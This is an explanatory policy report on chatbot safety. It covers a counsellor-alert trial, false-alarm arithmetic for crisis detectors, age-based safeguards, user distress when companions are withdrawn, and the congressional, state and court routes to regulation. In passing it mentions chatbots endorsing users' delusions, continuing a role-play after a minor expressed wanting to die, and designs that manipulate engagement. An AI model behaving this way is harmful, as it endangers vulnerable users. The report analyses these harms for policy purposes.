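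The team usually responded quickly, first trying to make contact after 11.5 minutes on average, but it reached only 73 of the 172 people who had triggered an alert (42.4%). In the first phase, before it began using text messages, it had reached 31%. Counsellors were on duty around the clock on weekdays only, and 8 of the 50 alerts from conversations came at the weekend. More than half of the people the team never reached went on chatting with Sona, though this does not show that they were safe.

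The counsellors completed 71 risk assessments. They found no recent suicidal thoughts and no past attempt in 30 of them. They found recent suicidal thoughts or a past attempt, but no current suicidal thoughts, in 40, and a person in acute danger in one. That person had not responded to any contact after a first alert and, a month later, answered only by text. A counsellor then asked the local crisis service to check on the person, who told the police they did not intend to die.

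The trial had no comparison group, so it cannot show that the calls prevented any harm. Participants had also named an emergency contact when they joined, which users of a general chatbot may not have done. The trial does show that even a well-staffed team can detect a risk and still fail to reach the person.

A company with far more users would face another difficulty, because even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when true emergencies are rare. Suppose a chatbot has one million users in a week, of whom 1,000 are in immediate danger. Its detector flags 90% of those in danger and correctly passes over 99% of everyone else:

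Users in danger who are flagged: 1,000 × 0.90 = 900

Users not in danger who are flagged: 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990

Share of flagged users who are in danger: 900 ÷ (900 + 9,990) ≈ 8%

About 11 of every 12 users the detector flags are not in immediate danger, and it still misses 100 people who are. A stricter detector might flag only 60% of those in danger and 0.1% of everyone else. Of the 1,599 people it flagged, 38% would be in danger, but it would miss another 400 who were.

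When Glasner and colleagues tested Sona's detector on a separate set of conversations, it flagged all 58 that clinicians had judged to show active suicidal thoughts, but also 2 of 309 that showed no sign of a crisis. These results somewhat overstate the detector's accuracy, because the researchers left out borderline conversations. Even at those rates, only about one in seven flagged users in the example would be in danger.

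OpenAI says ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users. With that many users, the first detector would flag about 10.9 million people a week. If reviewing each person's chats took five minutes, OpenAI would need roughly 22,700 full-time reviewers.

The tolerable number of false alarms depends on how the company responds to each one. Showing a hotline number to 9,990 people who don't need it does little harm, although people may stop reading a message they see too often. ChatGPT for Teens gave a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit disorder that the experts thought didn't need one. Sending the police to 9,990 homes would be indefensible. A call from a counsellor falls between the two. The few Sona participants whom researchers interviewed mostly appreciated the call, but several were surprised by it and wanted a clearer warning.

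### Whether age is the right line

Most of the bills mainly protect minors, but only 7% of the 185 accounts of harm that the Human Line Project collected concerned minors. This suggests that safeguards limited to minors would miss a large part of the harm. It does not show that a teenager is at less risk than an adult, because most chatbot users are adults and children may be less likely to find or fill in a support group's form.

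ChatGPT's teenage version, parental alerts and a ban on companions for minors would not have applied to Wongbandue, Stein-Erik Soelberg or most of the people in the seven suits filed against OpenAI in November 2025, because they were adults.

Age is clearly the right basis for safeguards against some harms. Sexual role-play with a chatbot is objectionable when the user is 13 because of the user's age, and it raises no comparable complaint when the user is a consenting adult. Age matters much less for delusions, since a 40-year-old in early psychosis may need more protection than a healthy 16-year-old.

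Suicide risk falls with age but does not drop suddenly at 18. In the first phase of the Sona trial, the odds that an adult reported recent thoughts of death or self-harm were about a third lower for each extra decade of age. A 19-year-old's risk is therefore probably closer to a 17-year-old's than to a 45-year-old's, but the 19-year-old has none of the protections reserved for minors.

There are good reasons to restrict adults less. They are entitled to make choices that others think unwise, they have no parent for the company to alert, and courts give the government more room to protect children. These reasons are strongest against bans, time limits and monitoring. They are much weaker against requiring chatbots to respond well to suicidal users or stop endorsing delusions, because few adults would lose anything they value. Some of the bills already extend some protections to adults. The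 GUARD Act's disclosure rules, for example, apply to users of every age.

Adults could also choose their own safeguards. Someone with bipolar disorder might, while well, ask a chatbot to contact his sister if his messages become grandiose or he stops sleeping. He would control who was told, which he could not do under a general duty to report him. He might cancel the arrangement as he became ill, so any cancellation would need to take effect after a delay.

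### When a companion changes or disappears

Safeguards can hurt people who are already attached to a chatbot. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) identifies 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 when a company changed, restricted or withdrew a companion that people were using. In 15 of them, the reasons included safety or compliance with laws or other outside rules. They include Replika's removal of erotic role-play and Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors.

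For 19 of these events, the researchers analysed about 7.1 million posts and comments on related Reddit forums, covering the period from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. Software checked them for signs of anxiety, stress, loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. To allow for wider trends, they also tracked forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa.

After a typical change, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10.1%, and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by 11.5%. If 1% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before, about 1.1% would do so afterwards. When a change removed a companion, or an important way of relating to it, the odds that a post expressed suicidal thoughts rose by a further 46% compared with milder changes.

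These figures probably overstate the effect of an ordinary change because, apart from complete losses of access, Do and colleagues included only changes that had provoked documented complaints. The estimate for suicidal expression is also uncertain enough to be consistent with no increase. Upset users may have posted more while contented ones stayed silent, which would make the forums look more distressed even if nobody's health had worsened. Two weeks is too short to show whether people recovered, though signs of stress began to fade.

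Distress at losing a companion is a reason to make the change carefully, but it does not prove that keeping the companion would have been better, since people also suffer when they give up something harmful. When a company offered no practical help, such as temporary access to the old version or a copy of past chats, the odds of posts expressing loneliness rose by a further 49%. Companies offered such help for only 8 of the 30 changes and gave adequate warning for only 10.

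The GUARD Act's freeze on existing companion accounts could cause this kind of disruption nationwide on a single day, and minors would lose their companions altogether. Companies would have 180 days before the freeze to warn users and gradually reduce their access, as Character.AI briefly did before its own ban.

Copies of old chats are harder to judge because they could comfort a grieving user but would also help someone with a delusion rebuild the same character in an app with weaker safeguards.

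## Should Congress, the states or the courts set the rules?

US Senate committees have approved chatbot bills with no recorded votes against them, but none had become law by early December 2026. Most members of Congress agree that chatbots can endanger children, but they disagree about whether companies should owe a general duty of care, whether families should be able to sue, and whether a federal law should displace state ones. Meanwhile, several states have passed their own laws, and families have gone to court.

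### What happened to the bills in Congress

On 30 April 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee voted 22–0 for the GUARD Act, which would bar minors from companion chatbots, according to eWeek's *Senate Panel Votes 22-0 to Restrict AI Chatbots for Children* (2026). The full Senate does not appear to have voted on it, and the majority leader largely controls which bills reach the floor. The Commerce Committee was also working on a rival approach based on parental controls.

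The House of Representatives passed the KIDS Act, a package of online safety measures, by 267 votes to 117 on 29 June. The fast-track procedure required a two-thirds majority, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026), and the package passed with 11 votes to spare. According to Rep. Schrier's office, the package would bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals when talking to minors and require them to remind minors that they are not human, encourage breaks and provide suicide prevention resources.

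Several senators called the package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. They mainly objected that it left out the duty of care in the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act, the clause they say gives the law its force (The Next Web's *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (2026)). In the hypothetical case of Nora, 15, a companion character continued its story after she said she wanted to die. The House rules would require the app to give her a crisis number, but apparently not to stop the story. Under a duty of care that covered the app, a court could ask why the company had shelved a safer version.

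Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, defended the package as "a workable compromise" in Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026). He had a point, because the Senate passed its own bill 91–3 in 2024 but the House never voted on it, and a modest law would protect more children than a strong bill that fails. Democratic Senators Maria Cantwell of Washington and Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut urged the House to reject the package, arguing that two very different bills with the same name would cause confusion and help technology companies. The Senate sponsors declared the House bill "dead", according to Crowell & Moring's *House Advances Bipartisan Kids' Online Safety Bill, But Senate Showdown Looms* (2026).

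On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee approved the Kids Online Safety Act, the CHATBOT Act, the Youth AI Privacy Act and a bill on AI toys, all by voice vote. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* that a fifth bill, requiring age verification on pornography sites, stalled because the committee lacked a quorum after a 15–13 vote. The House package already contains such a requirement. The committee also removed individuals' right to sue from the Youth AI Privacy Act, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center's update *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026).

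Birnbaum (2026), in *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*, describes the dispute between the House and Senate as a fight over whether to hold Meta and Google liable for harm to minors on social media, so much of it is not about chatbots. Both chambers' bills would make companies refer suicidal minors to help. That requirement might pass easily on its own, but it is tied to the much older dispute over social media liability.

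The House and Senate planned to negotiate in the autumn. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that by mid-September there was almost no chance of Congress acting on AI before the elections. Senate negotiators were drafting their broader bill, which would combine a duty of care with preemption of state laws. Stan reports that the duty would cover only catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. Ted Cruz, one of the negotiators, mentioned biological and nuclear threats. The duty would probably not apply to a chatbot that encourages one teenager to die. The negotiators had not published a text, but such a bill could override state chatbot laws without giving ordinary users any protection in return.

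### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control in January 2027. In the outgoing Congress's last weeks, Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin have focused on access to the courts. On 16 November they introduced a bill on arbitration clauses, which make customers agree in advance to settle disputes privately. The bill would stop companies from enforcing these clauses in cases where a minor was harmed online, according to Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*. As described, it would cover the clause Character.AI invoked against the Texas mother who testified as Jane Doe.

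Hawley and Durbin also have a measure in the Senate's draft of the annual defence bill, which Congress usually passes. The measure would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly facilitated the abuse. It might help in some cases of sexual exchanges with minors, but would do little for families whose complaints concern suicide or delusions. Myriam Gilles, a law professor at Northwestern University, told a Senate panel that without the arbitration bill, a right to sue could be "a right in name only".

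Democratic control will not by itself settle the dispute over a duty of care. Frank Pallone of New Jersey and Cantwell, the senior Democrats on the House and Senate committees, are both in line to become chairs, but Pallone agreed to the package without such a duty and Cantwell denounced it. However, some House Democrats accepted the compromise only because they were in the minority. Ted Lieu of California said in Politico's *Kids safety package wins House approval* that he would have written the bill differently.

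President Trump, whose administration prefers light regulation, could also veto new bills, as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. A veto is a smaller obstacle for child-safety bills than for most AI legislation, because Congress can override it with two-thirds of each chamber, and both the Senate's 2024 vote and the House's 2026 vote exceeded that share. In March 2026, the White House also endorsed parental controls and protections for minors against sexual and self-harm content.

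### The state laws already in force

Legislators in 49 states and the District of Columbia have introduced 464 relevant bills since 2025, according to a count cited in PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors as Federal Action Remains* (2026). Ambrose counts nearly 100. The larger figure includes bills on AI in fields such as health care, so the smaller one is a better estimate of the number specifically about chatbots.

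New York and California passed the first laws on companion chatbots. The table compares them as enacted.

| Subject | New York's companion law | California's SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | November 2025 | January 2026 |
| Chatbots covered | Those designed to simulate a sustained relationship, by remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions and discussing personal matters | Those that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship |
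| Notice that the chatbot is not human | At the start and every three hours, for everyone | When a reasonable person could be misled, and always for known minors |
| Suicide and self-harm | A protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services | A published protocol for preventing harmful content and referring users to crisis services |
| Extra rules for known minors | None | Break reminders every three hours and limits on sexual content |
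| Who can sue | The attorney general, for up to $15,000 a day | Anyone injured by a violation, for at least $1,000 per violation |

California's definition is broader because it depends on what a chatbot can do. ChatGPT could well meet it but fall outside New York's law, which covers only chatbots that are designed for a relationship and have all three features.

SB 243 is weaker than some of its supporters wanted. The version that passed the state Senate 28–4 would also have prohibited chatbots from manipulating users' engagement, according to Tech Oversight's *Conservative Opposition to AI Moratorium Emerges, CA Advances Chatbot Bill*. Legislators dropped that provision before final passage, so the law does little about dependence. The day Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, because he feared it could amount to a ban on minors' use of chatbots.

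The two laws address only part of what the lawsuits allege. If SB 243 had applied when Adam Raine was using ChatGPT, his parents could have argued that the replies they quote showed OpenAI's protocol had failed. OpenAI could have answered that ChatGPT referred him to help more than 100 times, which is much of what the law requires. California's limits on sexual content cover sexual images and statements telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct, so they might not cover a written role-play like the one Megan Garcia alleged. Neither law prohibits endorsing delusions, the complaint in Stein-Erik Soelberg's case, or requires a company to warn the police. New York requires notices for adults too, but Thongbue Wongbandue lived in New Jersey.

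Washington and Oregon passed similar laws in 2026 that take effect on 1 January 2027. Washington's law requires notices that the chatbot is an AI and bars sexually explicit or otherwise harmful content for minors. Its sponsor, Lisa Callan, said a national law would be better but the state could not wait.

The best-known state cases so far rely on older consumer protection laws. Florida and eight other states accuse OpenAI of deceiving the public about safety, which they can do without a chatbot law. Such a law would simplify some cases, because a state could prove that a required notice was missing instead of having to prove deception. But attorneys general may lack the staff or money to bring these cases, according to Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, which advocates AI regulation, in Transformer's *Six states, one playbook*.

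### Google and the state bills

Transformer examined bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska in March 2026. They closely resembled Oregon's law but were more favourable to companies in three ways:

- All except Georgia's exempted chatbots housed within another service, which could exclude some of Meta's and Google's.
- They limited victims' ability to sue, and the strictest left enforcement to the attorney general alone.
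- They narrowed the circumstances in which a company must treat a user as a minor. Hawaii's, for example, required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty".

Google supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and its representative suggested changes to the Hawaii bill at a hearing. The company did not respond to Transformer's questions about the exemptions or its role in shaping the legislation. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had not seen a model bill, but that Google had been consistent with legislators about what it wanted.

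The shared wording suggests that somebody circulated a text, but it does not prove that Google wrote it. Supporters of stricter rules also circulate text, and their People-First model bill reached seven states. The exemptions matter more than who wrote them, because an exemption for chatbots inside other services could exclude cases like that of Wongbandue, who met "Big sis Billie" in Facebook Messenger.

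The rule about minors is harder to judge. Jaisimha calls it a loophole because a company could ignore strong signs that a user is a child. Bagchi objects that even Hawaii's version might push companies to verify ages or collect more data. OpenAI already estimates age from the data it has, so a large company could probably meet a stricter standard without checking every user's ID, though a small one might not be able to.

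Google has also published proposals for federal law. *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* supports notices that chatbots are not sentient, a ban on gamified rewards for minors and "pause-and-direct" protocols for questions about self-harm. These could help some users, but Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* criticises the plan for proposing a special regulator for the most advanced AI while leaving more familiar harms largely to existing law. The Senate's September draft makes a similar division.

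### How the three routes compare

States have legislated fastest. New York's law took effect about a year after Garcia filed the first prominent lawsuit against Character.AI, while senators have promoted versions of the Kids Online Safety Act since 2022. Courts are slow to reach verdicts, but a lawsuit can lead a company to change its product long before trial. The Raines' suit probably hastened OpenAI's parental controls, though the Senate hearing and the federal inquiry may also have contributed.

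Only Congress can readily set a single rule for the whole country. Other companies would learn from a verdict against OpenAI that a design was risky, but they might not learn which design was safe. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) observes that a series of rulings could still create de facto standards before Congress acts.

Congress, the states and the courts all lack much expertise in how a chatbot should talk to a suicidal person. Congress could assign the details to an agency whose specialist staff could update them. Judges and juries depend on expert witnesses and see one dispute at a time, but courts can make a company hand over internal tests and emails. Those records may show what the company knew, which legislators otherwise have to learn from leaks.

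Families get compensation mainly through the courts. The GUARD Act and the CHATBOT Act would not give them a new right to sue, and only the state can enforce New York's companion law. California's minimum damages of $1,000 per violation would cover little of a lawyer's bill in a wrongful death case, though families can also seek their actual losses and legal fees. Families who win may still collect little if the company is bankrupt.

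### Whether federal law should displace state law

A federal law can set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. Supporters describe the House package as a floor, but a bipartisan coalition of 44 attorneys general warned that it could limit their power to enforce stronger protections. The exact wording matters because a court can strike down a state rule that conflicts with a federal one, even when Congress meant to leave states some freedom.

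In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That November, Republicans tried again to block state AI laws (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and his advisers to propose a federal replacement. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) notes that California had enacted more AI regulations than any other state.

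The order cannot repeal those laws. EPIC argues that no president or agency can erase them, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. This is true of a president acting alone, but an agency can displace state law where Congress has given it the power. The order also said the proposed federal law should not preempt state protections for children. That exception would cover much of SB 243, but New York's law protects adults and children equally and might not qualify.

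In June 2026 the White House offered to support the Kids Online Safety Act, federal age verification and a law against unauthorised digital replicas of people if Congress blocked state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*). The House passed its child-safety package that month without preemption.

A separate draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) specifies that the preemption covers laws on AI development. That description probably excludes a rule requiring an app to show a crisis number, but it might include a rule on how a company trains its model.

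The best case for preemption is that one chatbot serves the whole country. Ambrose warns that a patchwork of state laws would complicate compliance without necessarily protecting children. A company can easily handle some differences. If one state requires a break reminder every three hours and another every hour, it can show the reminder hourly everywhere. But one state could require companies to keep full transcripts for parents while another required them to delete children's chats. A large company could build separate versions, but a small one might leave a state altogether. If every company follows the strictest state's rules, voters in other states have little say.

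The case against preemption is that Congress may replace working protections with weak ones and then not return to the subject for years. In Axios' *AI+ Government*, Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media calls a "mediocre or weak" federal law that preempts the states a "nonstarter". The danger is greater with chatbots because they change quickly. ChatGPT is four years old, and most public cases about delusions date from 2025 or later. A state can respond to a new kind of harm in its next legislative session.

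Preemption could also end many of the lawsuits. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* lists the main claims against chatbot companies as defective design, failure to warn, negligence and deceptive trade practices, all of which rest largely on state law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a case about a balloon catheter that ruptured in a patient's artery, the Supreme Court held that federal approval of the device barred state-law claims of negligence and defective design. A chatbot law with a broad preemption clause could have the same effect unless Congress expressly preserved such claims.

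A federal floor that preserved state laws and lawsuits would give children in every state some protection without these losses. A ceiling would add only uniform rules for companies. Congress could deal with real conflicts by preempting only state rules that a company cannot obey at the same time. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the elections to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but thinks they could bring a federal standard.

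### Evidence for choosing between them

Researchers could use the new laws in Washington and Oregon to test what state legislation achieves. They could open test accounts in Oregon and in a state without a chatbot law, then send the same messages before and after 1 January 2027. If replies improve only in Oregon, the law probably works but people elsewhere are missing its benefits, which would support a federal minimum standard. If replies improve everywhere at once, companies may be applying one state's rules nationwide, in which case the patchwork of state laws would burden them less than the industry fears. Testing chatbots that the law does not cover would help to rule out a general improvement in the models.

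Better replies would not prove that fewer people come to harm. California will require annual reports on crisis referrals from July 2027, but a rise in referrals could mean that more users are in danger or that chatbots are better at identifying them. The number of hospital visits for self-harm would be a better measure, though one state's law might change it too little to detect.

Researchers could test the lawsuits' influence by tracking whether companies change the features that a court allows families to challenge, and whether companies that haven't been sued do the same. The argument for preemption would become stronger if companies began withdrawing from states or showed that they could not obey two laws at once. Bluesky, for example, withdrew from Mississippi over age checks for social media. Similar withdrawals by chatbot makers after 1 January would be better evidence for preemption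 than the number of bills.
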